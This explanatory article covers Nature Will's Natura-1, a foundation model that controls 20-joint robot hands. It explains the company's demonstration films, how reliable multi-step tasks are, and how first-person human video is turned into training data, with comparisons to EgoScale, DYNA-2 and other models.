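# Natura-1: Nature Will's foundation model for robot hands

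## What was announced, and who made it

Natura-1 is an AI model that controls robot hands. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs the hands' next movements. The start-up Nature Will (自然意志) released it on 13 October 2026 and presents it as a general foundation model for the physical world, meaning a single model for many kinds of manual work, including tasks it was not trained on.

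The AI news outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) gave the main figures the next day in *Natura-1发布* (2026), carried on the portal NetEase (网易). Natura-1 has 50 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of those parameters for each piece of input. Nature Will first trained it on a million hours of human experience, filmed from the viewpoint of the person wearing the camera. Each robot hand has 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, usually one per driven joint. The control loop takes 100 milliseconds, so the hands get new commands about ten times a second.

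Some of these figures changed as outlets repeated them. DoNews' *自然意志*, a one-line news flash, describes the control as "millisecond-level", which, taken literally, is about a hundred times too fast. The amount of video also varies, from one million hours in Machine Heart's article, which is the safer figure, to "several million" in a rival outlet's headline.

### The release

In October, Nature Will released a technical report, *The Will to Act* (行动的意志), and a set of videos. The report describes tests on the company's own robots, with a success rate of 53.4%, or 59.1% with memory and error correction added. Guo Haiwei, a reporter for the business outlet LatePost (晚点), described the videos in *数百万小时、500 亿参数，自然意志的 Scaling 信仰* (2026). Six show long manual jobs, each in one continuous take at original speed. The team told Guo they knew these would not remove every doubt, so they also filmed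 29 minutes without a cut, with the model attempting tasks it had not trained on.

Nature Will seems to offer no public download of Natura-1's weights (its trained parameters) and no interface through which outside programmers could send the model a task. The team told LatePost that it plans to have more and more people "play" with Natura-1 in person. On the same day, the American company Physical Intelligence, which wants one model to control any robot on any task, opened a test version of such an interface. Its customers can upload their own data, adapt the company's models and run them on their own robots, though there is a waiting list. Outsiders can therefore start to check Physical Intelligence's models, whereas nearly everything now known about Natura-1's performance comes from Nature Will.

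English-language coverage was thin and rather excited. The technology journalist John Koetsier covered the story for Forbes and summarised it on his own site (Koetsier (2026), in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*). He asks readers to imagine telling a robot to pick up an oddly shaped mug it has never seen, but he doesn't report a test with one. In a second summary, he says big questions remain about real-world success rates and rigorous testing.

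The German finance site FinanzNachrichten reposted the company's English press release, *Physical AI Lab Nature Will Unveils Natura-1, First General Foundation Model* (2026). The headline continues "for the Physical World", presenting Natura-1 as the first such model in the whole field. The line underneath claims only that it is "Nature Will's first Physical General Foundation Model". Machine Heart's Chinese article also makes the narrower claim.

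According to LatePost, the team thought Natura-1 belonged to neither of the two established families of robot model and wanted a new word for it. They considered calling it just "Model", because the system contained only one model, before settling on "general foundation model for the physical world".

### The company

Ding Ning, an assistant professor of electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Nature Will in January 2026. Machine Heart describes it as a research company pursuing "physical AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Nature Will defines physical AGI as a general model that perceives, predicts, reasons and acts in the real world in a closed loop, where each action changes what the cameras pick up next and the model must respond.

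The team told Machine Heart that they started because they thought a general model of this kind might be possible, and because first-person video of people at work had become practical to collect in very large amounts. Their method comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where developers have had great success by enlarging the model and its training data together. Nature Will tested designs on small models with little data and scaled up the ones that worked. The team had not settled on 50 billion parameters at the outset.

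LatePost found that Nature Will runs much like a language-model lab. Its researchers built their own sensor gloves and data pipeline, and wrote their own software for training and running the model. Ding told the outlet that even after all the small-scale experiments, he was unsure the full model would work until its training run finished. The researchers also insisted that the scores and videos were the least important thing about Natura-1, which they see as an early step with plenty of room to improve on its 59% score. That view is convenient for them given the score, but it also fits how they built the model, since a team that bets on scale will care more about whether the next, larger version improves.

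Building a model with fifty billion parameters and a million hours of video in nine months must have cost a lot, but it is unclear how much money Nature Will has raised. The best public evidence is a change in the Chinese business register, which the Securities Times (证券时报) reported in *蚂蚁集团、宁德时代入股智能机器人研发商自然意志* on 17 July 2026. The new shareholders included wholly owned subsidiaries of Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, and CATL, the battery manufacturer. Registered capital rose to 1.7772 million yuan, roughly a quarter of a million dollars. This is the nominal value of the company's shares, not the amount invested, and investors in a promising start-up commonly pay many times the nominal value. The notice doesn't give the price, the valuation or the size of either stake.

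The business writer 降噪NoNoise (2026), in *蚂蚁的具身智能野心*, counted at least eight disclosed Ant investments by mid-September 2026. In 2025 Ant mostly invested in makers of robot bodies and parts, including the humanoid maker Unitree and a specialist in robot hands. In 2026 it shifted to data and models, and it invested in Nature Will in July. Ant also owns a competitor of Nature Will, the robot-model company Ant Lingbo (蚂蚁灵波), which released six models that same month and was soon seeking 1.5 billion yuan from investors. A large company that is unsure which approach will win might well want a stake in several, so the investment is weak evidence that Ant thinks Nature Will's approach is the best one.

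Nature Will is a Beijing company, though English descriptions place it in San Francisco, apparently because the press release has a San Francisco dateline. Machine Heart calls it a Beijing company, and it is registered as 北京自然意志科技有限公司, a legal name that begins with "Beijing". Both Machine Heart and the register date its founding to January 2026. The founder teaches at a Beijing university. A dateline marks where a release is issued, and companies often choose one with their intended readers in mind. Nature Will may also have an office or staff in California, but the dateline doesn't establish that.

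### Teaching a robot to open a jar

A few terms come up constantly in discussions of models like Natura-1, and one household task can explain them. A two-handed robot stands at a table with a jam jar on it, and someone tells it to open the jar.

The part of the system that decides how to move is the **policy**. It is a function, in the mathematical sense, from what the robot senses and what the person asked for to the robot's next movements. Researchers commonly write it as

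a = π(o, ℓ)

where o is the observation (the camera images and usually the present position of the joints), ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and π is the policy. The computer evaluates this function over and over. If opening the jar takes fifteen seconds and the loop takes a tenth of a second, it goes round about 150 times, and a lid that slips at round 60 changes the observation at round 61.

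The contents of the action depend on the **embodiment**, the robot body that the policy controls. Most robot models so far have worked with a gripper, a two-jawed claw. The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) defines a gripper's action as the pose of the wrist plus one number for how wide the jaws are open. The pose takes six numbers, for position and orientation, so the total is seven. With 20 finger joints in place of the jaws, the total is 26 for each hand, and those joints have to move together to keep the jar from slipping. The same commands would move another maker's hand differently because its joints are in different places.

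Engineers usually collect training data for a policy through **teleoperation**, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, perhaps with sensor gloves. The operator uses the robot to open a jar many times while a computer records the images and joint positions at every moment. Engineers then train a neural network to produce the movements that the operator made in each situation. The resulting policy may be decent at opening jars, but it will probably fail on a bottle with a pump top, and the operator will have to record new demonstrations.

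A **robot foundation model** is an attempt to avoid this job-by-job routine. It is one large model, trained on broad data, that should control a robot on many tasks and respond to instructions in words. Training has two stages, of which the first, **pretraining**, is by far the larger. Natura-1 was pretrained on the million hours of human experience, and that footage probably shows people unscrewing a great many lids, among many other everyday tasks. From such material a model can learn regularities that hold for jars in general, such as that one hand has to brace the glass while the other turns the lid.

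The model can't learn from people how to control a robot's fingers, which differ from human ones in length, strength and number of joints. It learns this in **post-training**, a later and much smaller round of training that fits the pretrained model to a particular robot or task. Nature Will used what Machine Heart calls limited robot data for this round. Short descriptions of Natura-1 tend to omit that it learned from robots as well as from people.

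### Why robots had nothing like a chatbot's model

Pretraining also made chatbots possible, and the data for them already existed because people had spent decades putting text on the internet. No archive of robots' joint positions accumulated in the same way. In *A Survey of Datasets Collection and Processing for Embodied Intelligence*, Ding Guiguang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that robotics differs from language and image research because it could not draw directly on masses of internet data.

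Besides data, Hao, Tang and Zheng, in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a review for China's science foundation journal, list the difficulty of building large models for robots and of making them train and run efficiently. But people in the industry keep coming back to data. In *蚂蚁灵波拟融资15亿后*, Jiang (2026) asked why robot "brains" had lagged behind robot bodies, and a lack of data was the main reason he heard at Ant Lingbo. Robot models have had less data and fewer parameters than language models, and they face a far more complicated world.

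Ant Lingbo's chief scientist, Shen Yujun, illustrated the complication to Jiang with the example of a cat behind a glass door. A model that labels pictures can easily answer "cat", but a robot that has to walk over to the cat must first detect the glass, and captioned pictures teach it little about that. The recordings laboratories have are also narrow. Jiang notes that most robot demonstrations take place at a table, with the objects at a fixed height, while real work often involves reaching up, bending down or moving the whole base because the arm is too short.

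For some years, developers worked around the shortage by taking a model already trained on internet text and pictures and training it to output movements. The American company Generalist AI wrote in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that this method carries over general knowledge of objects and word meanings, but lacks a way to train at large scale on physical data itself. Such a model can identify the jar's lid and has learned that lids come off, but it has had little training in turning one.

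The shortage is worse for hands with many fingers. *Physical AI* attributes this partly to teleoperation, since steering 20 joints remotely is much harder than steering one, and partly to the lack of a common format, because every model of hand has its own set of movements. Nature Will's team described a deeper problem to Machine Heart. A robot can gather data only in places where it can already do the work, which requires data that somebody has already gathered there. Adding more operators with more gloves would extend data collection to new places slowly and at great expense. The team concluded that the data had to come from outside robotics, and the obvious source was people, who use their hands all day and can wear a camera while they do.

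## Dexterity: what robot hands find hard, and the six demonstrations

After picking something up, people often need to move it within the hand, such as when they turn a key to face the lock or work a pen from the palm to the fingertips. **Dexterity** in a robot hand is the ability to use the fingers to bring an object into the position a task needs without losing control of it. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, sorts the tests of dexterity into eight skills: grasping, turning an object within the hand, using tools, coordinating two hands, operating things with moving parts, handling soft or fragile objects, fitting parts together, and dispensing measured amounts by controlling force.

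A welding arm in a car factory has precision, strength and speed but no dexterity. Makers of robot hands tend to advertise the first three because they are easy to measure. *一只土生土长的杭州灵巧手* (Zhou and Chen, 2026), published by Tide News, describes two hands sold by the Hangzhou company Xynova (曦诺未来). One returns to the same position to within 0.2 millimetres. The other pushes with at least 15 newtons at each fingertip, holds 20 kilograms and adjusts its force in under 10 milliseconds. A buyer can't tell from these figures whether either hand can turn a pen round. Conversely, Pei describes an experimental hand that can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its fingertips push with only 2.14 newtons on average, about the weight of a large apple.

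Real jobs often need several of these qualities together. *狂揽10亿*, from the technology outlet 智东西 (2026), gives the example of pushing a thin, soft cable into a connector on a car assembly line. The push takes 2 newtons, and the plug won't go in if the angle is off by one degree. A robot stops at this step, but a worker does it with two fingers in three seconds.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts more than 65 years of attempts to get robot arms and hands to manipulate objects. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that current humanoid robots will not become dexterous either, however much investors spend on training them.

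### A gripper and a hand

A policy has to set 14 values at each moment to control two arms with grippers, seven for each arm, and 52 if the arms have 20-joint hands instead. At ten rounds of commands a second, a 72-second job takes 720 rounds, which is about 37,000 values with hands and 10,000 with grippers.

That is less than four times as many, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster. Suppose each finger joint could do only three things: bend, straighten or stay still. A gripper's jaws would have three options at each moment, while a hand with 20 joints would have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This is what Machine Heart means when it says the complexity grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom.

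In practice the useful combinations are far fewer, because the joints of a finger tend to move together. Pei reports a study by the electronics company Xiaomi, which examined 1,827 factory procedures and found that designers could link some joints mechanically with little loss. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved stable grasps 15 to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15, and the gains shrank beyond 23. Xiaomi has an interest in this result because it makes a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, and a stable grasp requires the least dexterity of anything on Pei's list. Still, most of the expensive hands of 2026 have 20 to 22. Natura-1's hands have 20, which is typical if a motor drives each joint independently. Makers count degrees of freedom differently, and one widely used hand has 12 joints but only six independent controls.

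The extra joints help when the object has to move within the hand. A gripper can pick up a brush lying flat on a table, but the brush stays at the same angle to the jaws. To write, the robot has to swing its whole arm round or put the brush down and try another grip. A hand can hold the brush between thumb and finger while another finger pushes the handle upright.

This is difficult because the contacts keep changing. Moving a fingertip a millimetre further is harmless in the air, but will dent or tear a sheet of dough that the fingertip is already touching. The policy therefore has to keep track of which fingers are touching what, often when the fingers block the camera's view. Many systems for turning objects in the hand have worked only with a fixed object, a set starting position or ideal sensors, according to Machine Heart's *CoRL 2026重磅开源* (2026), an article on a rival system from the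 hand maker Sharpa.

Soft objects are also difficult because handling them changes their shape. Six numbers are enough to describe a box's position and orientation, but a sheet of dough can sag or fold anywhere. Passing the dough from one hand to the other is harder still, because both hands hold it for a moment. It drops if the first hand lets go too early and stretches if that hand lets go too late.

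A robot hand also has little time to react. An object that slips free falls about five centimetres in the 100 milliseconds between one of Natura-1's commands and the next. Some developers add a separate, faster controller that responds to contact, but Nature Will put the hand movements into the main model. Its head of architecture told LatePost that hand movements come purely from experience and that language can't describe them, since words lose much of the contact, force and continuous motion.

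### The six films

In its press release, Nature Will gives Natura-1 two priorities, "dexterous workflow" and following instructions zero-shot. The six videos are evidence for the first. They show a pair of robot hands wrapping wontons, making tea, assembling a yogurt bowl, packing a parcel, applying a protective film to a phone screen and writing with a calligraphy brush. The wonton video lasts 72 seconds and the phone video about three minutes. The exact lengths of the other four are unclear, but the longest of the six runs somewhat over three minutes.

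LatePost lists the demands that the films make on the model as soft objects, delicate handling, coordinating tools, planning over many steps, precise assembly and continuous control of force. Most jobs involve more than one of these:

- **Making tea** involves tools and hot or cold liquid, whose weight shifts as the hand tilts the vessel.
- **The yogurt bowl** is mainly a test of sequence, with wet and loose ingredients that need different handling.
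- **Packing a parcel** means working with packaging that bends and has to end up closed around something.
- **Calligraphy** needs steady control of force, because the brush tip bends and the width of a stroke depends on how hard it presses. The hand can't take a bad stroke back.

Wrapping a wonton goes roughly as follows. One hand supports the skin, a thin sheet of dough, in its palm while the other places some filling on it. The hands then fold the skin over the filling and pinch along the edge to close the parcel. The difficulty is in supporting the dough as its shape changes at every step, pinching firmly enough to seal the edge without tearing it, and swapping the hands' roles at the right moment. A practised cook does all this in a few seconds, so 72 seconds is slow unless the film covers several wontons.

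The phone job has more stages:

1. The robot wipes the screen.
2. It fits an alignment frame, which has the protective film already inside, over the phone.
3. Both hands line up the frame and press it down.
4. One hand holds the phone and frame against a fixture while the other draws out the backing sheet in one continuous pull.
5. The fingertips push along the edges and corners to drive out air bubbles.

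The frame provides some of the precision, as it does for people who use the same kind of kit. The fourth stage is probably the best test of dexterity in the video, because the two hands do different things at once and either can spoil the other's work. The phone shifts if the holding hand gives way, and the film may crease if the pulling hand jerks.

Machine Heart lists only language and vision as Natura-1's inputs. A cook wrapping wontons feels the filling and dough spring back, which a camera can't detect directly. The lack of touch may matter less than this suggests, since Pei cites hands that estimate an object's stiffness from the behaviour of their own tendons, without cameras or touch sensors. But touch does seem to help. In one system Pei covers, fingertip sensors raised success by 25% on average. *Physical AI* leaves open whether training on human data still helps in tasks that need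 sustained force. Of the six demonstrations, the calligraphy film comes closest to testing this.

Nature Will trained Natura-1 to do the jobs in the six films, which Machine Heart describes as a test of how fine and lasting a skill can be after training. The films therefore show skill, but they are not evidence that the model can do a job it hasn't practised. The company made the separate 29-minute film for that reason.

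It is unclear how much robot data each task took, because Machine Heart's word "limited" describes the data for all of post-training. The American company Dyna Robotics used up to ten hours of robot data per task in tests of its own model, DYNA-2. The wonton film would be impressive if Nature Will needed about that much, but if it needed several hundred hours, the result would look more like the old method of training for each job separately, with a better starting point.

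### Ten steps in a row

Long jobs are hard for a reason that has little to do with fingers. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of getting through all of it is

P = pⁿ

A job with ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, succeeds about 60% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. The four-point improvement in each step would be hard to notice in a short demonstration, but it cuts the job's failure rate from about 40% to about 10%.

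*Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) gives a real example of such an improvement. In April 2026, Generalist AI's GEN-1 averaged 99% success on several simple tasks, up from its predecessor's 64%. At those rates, a job chaining ten such tasks would succeed about 1% of the time with the older model and 90% with GEN-1.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but a frame that goes on slightly crooked makes every later step harder. It also ignores retries. If the robot notices each failure and can try that step once more, a ten-step task with a 95% success rate per attempt succeeds about 97.5% of the time. Retrying is possible when wiping a screen, but not after tearing a wonton skin.

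The same arithmetic helps in judging the films. All six are single takes at original speed, and according to Machine Heart nobody intervened. Suppose each of ten steps worked only 30% of the time. A team could film each step until it worked and splice the results together after about 33 tries in total. To get one clean run in a single take, it would need about 170,000 attempts on average, which at three minutes each is nearly a year of filming day and night. The single take therefore matters most, because an uncut film of a long job is good evidence that the individual steps work fairly often. Original speed matters too, since speeding up a film can hide long pauses.

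The films are much weaker evidence about the whole job, because Nature Will could have made many attempts and released the best. Suppose the phone job worked one time in ten, as it would if it had ten steps that each worked about 79% of the time. A team that filmed 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success, and the attempts would last just over an hour in total. The film of that success would look the same as one from a robot that succeeds every time. To tell the two apart, a viewer would need to know how many attempts there were or see a run of consecutive ones. The company's measured success rate of 53.4%, on a separate set of tests, is a better guide to reliability than any of the films.

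A single take also doesn't show how much the setting could change. The phone might always have started in the same place, under the same light. A film can't rule out that a person was steering the hands remotely, so viewers have to take the company's word that no one was. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but a live demonstration with a visitor's own phone would be more convincing than another film.

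### A hand trained for embroidery

Agilink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, took a narrower approach the same month. Kardoudi (2026), in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, reports that Fu Xianghong, a master of the Suzhou style, taught the company's OmniHand 3 Ultra to embroider. The hand can divide silk into finer strands, thread a needle, mount the cloth on a frame and sew. Splitting silk and threading a needle demand finer control than anything in Nature Will's films, except possibly the calligraphy.

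The number of joints doesn't explain the difference, since Pei lists a version of Agilink's hand, the Ultra-M, with 20 degrees of freedom, the same as Natura-1's hands. The Ultra-M also has a touch sensor in each of its five fingertips, more than 300 sensing points in the palm, and a separate controller for contact. Touch presumably helps a lot with silk, because a strand about to snap looks much like one that isn't.

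Agilink's result shows how well a robot hand with good sensors can learn one craft from an expert teacher. It doesn't suggest that the same hand could wrap a wonton without further training. The two companies' demonstrations also don't show which system is better. *Physical AI* warns against ranking even published studies of dexterous hands, because they use different hands, objects, numbers of trials and definitions of success, and promotional films are even harder to compare.

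Nature Will wasn't the first to film one hand doing many jobs. In May the start-up Genesis AI showed a robot hand cracking eggs, chopping vegetables, wrapping tape around wires and solving a Rubik's cube at normal speed. Koetsier describes the hand as "supposedly fully autonomous" in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*. Solving the cube probably involves more turning of an object within the hand than any of Nature Will's six jobs. The stronger argument for Natura-1 is that a single model learned all six skills, mostly from human experience, but that depends on how Nature Will did the post-training. If one round covered all six jobs, the films show one model with a broad set of skills. If the company trained a separate copy for each film, they show six specialized models with the same starting point, which would still be useful but much closer to what Agilink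 did.

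## Learning from a million hours of human video

The skills shown in all six films build on the same pretraining on human video, so the claim that Natura-1 is a general model depends heavily on how much a robot can learn from such video. A general model needs data from many different tasks and places. Nature Will's team told Machine Heart that robots can't supply this data because they can collect it only where they already work.

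Taken literally, that claim about robots is false, because a teleoperator can steer a robot through a job that its policy can't do, in any kitchen with room for the machine. The obstacles are practical: Peng (2026), in *专访蚂蚁数科*, an interview with Ant's data business, mentions that robots are scarce and expensive, need skilled operators, and lose time to breakdowns, charging and maintenance. Yi (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an investigation for the business outlet Huxiu (虎嗅), found that teleoperated data sells for about 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, compared with 100 to 300 for data recorded without a robot.

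At those prices, a million hours of teleoperation would cost 500 million to a billion yuan, or roughly $70–140 million. If each robot recorded 2,000 hours a year, 500 robots could do it in a year. That is a lot of money and machinery, but not unreasonable for this industry. The better argument for human video is variety. A fleet of 500 robots would be in at most 500 places at once, and robots are hard to move, whereas a person with a camera already moves between places such as work and home. One collection of 20,854 hours of human video, described below, covers 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects, averaging about two hours per scene.

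People can also record training data without robots by using a handheld gripper. The industry calls such recordings UMI data, after the "universal manipulation interface" that popularised the idea. The device records its own movements, so the data is cleaner than video. The headline of NetEase's *50小时Ego只等于5小时UMI，跟头部供应商聊了背后的逻辑* (2026) equates 50 hours of first-person video with only five hours of UMI data. At that ratio, Natura-1's million hours would equal 100,000 hours of UMI data, which is about what Xiaomi used to pretrain its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue. The ratio surely varies by task, though, and a handheld gripper doesn't record how fingers move, so video of bare hands is the more natural choice for a company that wants to control 20-joint hands.

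### From a film of a hand to a robot's movements

A policy needs both observations and actions to learn from, but a video of someone opening a jar contains only the observations, because a camera records pixels and not joint angles. Most of the work goes into reconstructing the actions. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in enough detail to follow. The team behind it came mainly from NVIDIA, and Nature Will's pipeline may differ at any step.

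The filming is simple. Yi describes a clothing factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a small head-mounted camera while they do their normal jobs. Ant's researchers have tried a smartphone in a neck holder instead. The collectors then discard footage in which something blocks the lens or the wearer leaves the task unfinished. Yi filmed about half an hour of table-wiping and similar chores for one platform, which credited a little over 20 minutes.

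The next problem is that the wearer's head moves. A wrist that is perfectly still will slide across the picture when the head turns. Software for SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) works out where the camera was at each moment, mostly from the way the background shifts. Another program estimates the pose of the hand as 21 keypoints, one at the wrist and the rest along the fingers, each with a position and an orientation relative to the camera. Together they give the wrist's pose in the room:

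W(t) = T(t) · H₁(t)

Here H₁(t) is the wrist's pose as seen from the camera at time t, T(t) is the camera's pose in the room, and W(t) is the wrist's pose in the room.

A position in one room is useless to a robot in another. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep only the wrist's movement since the start of a short stretch of action:

ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹ · W(t)

Multiplying by the inverse of the starting pose makes ΔW independent of the wrist's initial position and orientation in the room. If a wrist moves four centimetres forward and turns 90 degrees to loosen a lid, ΔW is the same in a kitchen in Beijing as on a laboratory bench, and a robot's wrist can carry out the same command.

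The fingers are harder, because the robot's are a different shape. **Retargeting** is the conversion of recorded human hand motion into joint positions for a robot hand. In EgoScale, a program turns the 21 keypoints into angles for the 22 joints of a hand made by Sharpa. It searches for the angles that best reproduce the human posture without exceeding what the joints can do. Engineers often write a problem of this kind as

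minimise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(q) − xᵢ‖² over q, with q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

where q is the list of joint angles, xᵢ is the position of human keypoint i, and fᵢ(q) is where the matching point on the robot hand would end up. If a person's thumb bends further than the robot's can, the program stops at the robot's limit and settles for the nearest posture. Each moment of film then comes with 28 numbers per hand, six for the wrist and 22 for the fingers.

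Using only the wrist movements would be much easier than including the fingers, so Zheng and colleagues tested that approach. The resulting policies did badly on all their tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. Recording fingertip positions worked better but was unreliable, because a small error in a fingertip's position could produce an impossible posture once a program converted it into joint angles. Full retargeting gave the most consistent results. This is decent evidence that a dexterous model needs to learn finger movements from the video, and not just a general idea of what people do with objects.

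Finally, each clip needs a description in words so the model can learn which movements go with which instruction. Writing these by hand for a million hours of video would be impractical. For its UMI recordings, Xiaomi had a vision-language model cut long recordings into clips and describe what changed in each. A similar method would presumably work for first-person video.

Some developers avoid estimating hand poses for part or all of their video. *DreamDojo* (2026) uses 44,000 hours of first-person video to train a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see. It labels actions with "latent actions", short lists of numbers that a network produces by compressing the change in the picture from one moment to the next. This works on any video, even when the hands are hard to track. But the numbers don't correspond to particular joints, so the model has to learn later how they relate to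 a real robot's controls.

### What more video buys

In 2025, researchers still had little video suited to this purpose. Older collections such as Ego4D were large, but they lacked built-in hand-pose labels and weren't mainly about handling objects. *EgoDex* (2025) supplied 829 hours of video with accurate labels, covering 194 tabletop tasks from tying shoelaces to folding laundry. The wearers used Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose calibrated cameras track every joint of the hand during filming. The headset costs thousands of dollars, which makes it impractical for filming in ten thousand workplaces.

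EgoScale, which came out in February 2026, prioritized quantity. Most of its 20,854 hours of video came from ordinary cameras in ordinary places, and software estimated the hand poses afterwards. Shops and consumer goods account for 20% of the footage and homes for less than 10%. Zheng and colleagues added EgoDex as a smaller, more accurate supplement.

They then measured the effect of quantity directly by pretraining versions of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They trained each version further on robot demonstrations of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, picking a single card off a tight deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The training used 20 demonstrations for the shirt and 100 for each of the other tasks. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, rose from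 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 with 20,000.

The model's error in predicting human movements, on film it hadn't seen, also fell very regularly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

L is the error and D is the amount of video. Formulas that relate performance to the amount of data are called scaling laws. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but then L would be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours, and the error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

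According to this law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues saw no evidence of diminishing returns, which is fair if one counts in doublings, but the returns per hour of film diminish quickly, since doubling 10,000 hours takes ten times as much new film as doubling 1,000. The law must also break down at some point, because it predicts zero error at around three million hours and people's movements are never perfectly predictable. The published coefficients are so heavily rounded that the predicted error could reach zero anywhere from about one million to 15 million hours. A million hours is therefore near or beyond the point where EgoScale's law can no longer hold, so the law is not much help in predicting how good Natura-1 should be.

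EgoScale's best-known result, a 54% improvement in average success over a model with no pretraining, also required a short training stage between pretraining and the final training on each job. For this stage, Zheng and colleagues used matching cameras to record people and robots doing the same 344 tabletop tasks. They used about 50 hours of human recordings and only four hours of robot recordings.

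Those four hours mattered a lot, as a further test showed. The team gave the model one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of each new job. It folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55%. Versions without either the large pretraining or the short matching stage failed. The matching stage had included some folding, so the shirt task was not entirely new. Pretraining on video greatly reduced the amount of robot data the model needed, but did not replace it.

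### From twenty thousand hours to a million

Six months later Dyna Robotics used about fifty times as much video, pretraining DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person footage and no robot data. Dyna Robotics (2026) compares this to 170 years of waking life, which is right for someone awake 16 hours a day. The labels combined 3D hand tracking with approximate actions derived from wrist poses and signs of grasping.

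Dyna trained the model at four sizes of data set and tested each version in two ways. The first used 39 tasks and no robot training. It seems to have measured how well the model predicted recorded robot movements, and every score improved with more video. For the other test, on 14 separate tasks, Dyna gave the model up to ten hours of robot data per task. topicqueue gives the average scores:

| Human video (hours) | Average score on 14 tasks | Gain over the previous row |
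|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | |
| 10,000 | 28% | 8 points |
| 100,000 | 45% | 17 points |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 8 points |

The average gain is 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. But one of Dyna's tasks, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90% at a million. If that task is one of the 14 and they all count equally, it contributed more than six of the eight points gained in that last step. The other 13 tasks would then have improved by only about two points on average, despite 900,000 more hours of video.

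If the average trend continues, DYNA-2 would score about 64% on the same tasks with ten million hours. The smallest past gain would put it at 61% and the largest at 70%, so a score in the sixties is a reasonable guess if nothing else changes. Someone may well test this, since the retailer JD.com (京东) plans to gather ten million hours within two years with the help of up to 600,000 people, and Dyna is aiming for the same amount.

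Extrapolating further would be rash, because there are only four points and the gains between them differ by a factor of two. The trend also can't predict performance on an individual task. The results after 100,000 hours would have wrongly suggested that human video was useless for key-turning. And at 11 points per tenfold increase, reaching 90% would take more than two billion hours of video, or about 260,000 years. If robots of this kind become reliable, it will probably be because developers also improved the models, the robot data and the hardware. Dyna's co-founder Jason Ma similarly argued that models, data and hardware have to advance together in *再访Dyna Robotics* (2026), an interview with the podcast Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101). Ma placed robotics at a stage somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models.

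The trend also isn't direct evidence about Natura-1. Its 53.4% success rate is almost identical to DYNA-2's 53%, but the companies used different tasks, robots and scoring.

Dyna's press release makes the results sound better than the table does. It says that success in "high-precision manufacturing tasks" rose from 20% to 80–90%. Many reports treated this as the overall result, but according to topicqueue, it comes from a single task. The release also calls the scaling law "powered entirely by human data". That is true of pretraining, but at ten hours for each of 14 tasks, the robot data could total 140 hours.

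Other companies have found the same general pattern. JD.com tested its own model with about 5,300 to 53,000 hours of video and saw no levelling off, though this is only a tenfold range. The most useful recent result is from NVIDIA, which released its model GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026. Its pretraining data included more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, as well as data from teleoperated robots and handheld grippers. Yi reports that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% with none of the human video to 70% with all of it. EgoScale compared pretraining on human video with no pretraining, which leaves open whether the video is merely better than nothing. The GR00T 2 result suggests that it helps even when a developer already has plenty of other data.

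None of these companies is neutral, since each designed and scored its own tests and most sell or plan to sell what they tested. But they used different robots and methods, and all found that more human video helped, so the basic claim behind Natura-1's pretraining is probably true. It is still unclear how much the last several hundred thousand hours add.

### Nature Will's recipe

Natura-1 was trained on about 48 times as much human video as EgoScale and about as much as DYNA-2. Its training follows the same broad plan, but also uses language, images and ordinary video with the recorded actions. Machine Heart describes the post-training on robot data as one efficient round. The hope is that this round will be enough for all tasks, whereas EgoScale and DYNA-2 both needed robot data for each new task.

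Nature Will most likely trained Natura-1 on slightly more than a million hours of video. Koetsier reports "over a million", and the LatePost article calls Natura-1 a model of the "million-hour class". The "several million hours" in that article's headline is probably an exaggeration.

Both figures may also be correct but count different things. Yi found that the hours people record, the hours a platform accepts and the hours a customer accepts often differ. Nature Will might have collected several million hours and kept one million. In any case, the difference matters less than it seems. On a log scale, going from one million to three million hours is about half of a tenfold increase, which would add about five points on DYNA-2's trend.

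The source of the video is unclear. To film a million hours in the nine months before the release, Nature Will would have needed about 660 people wearing cameras for eight hours every working day, and more to make up for rejected footage. The company probably bought at least part of the video. Mifeng (觅蜂科技), a Chinese supplier spun off from AgiBot, had produced more than a million hours by the end of August. At the market prices Yi found, a million hours would cost 100 to 300 million yuan (about $14–42 million), though a buyer of that size could presumably get a discount.

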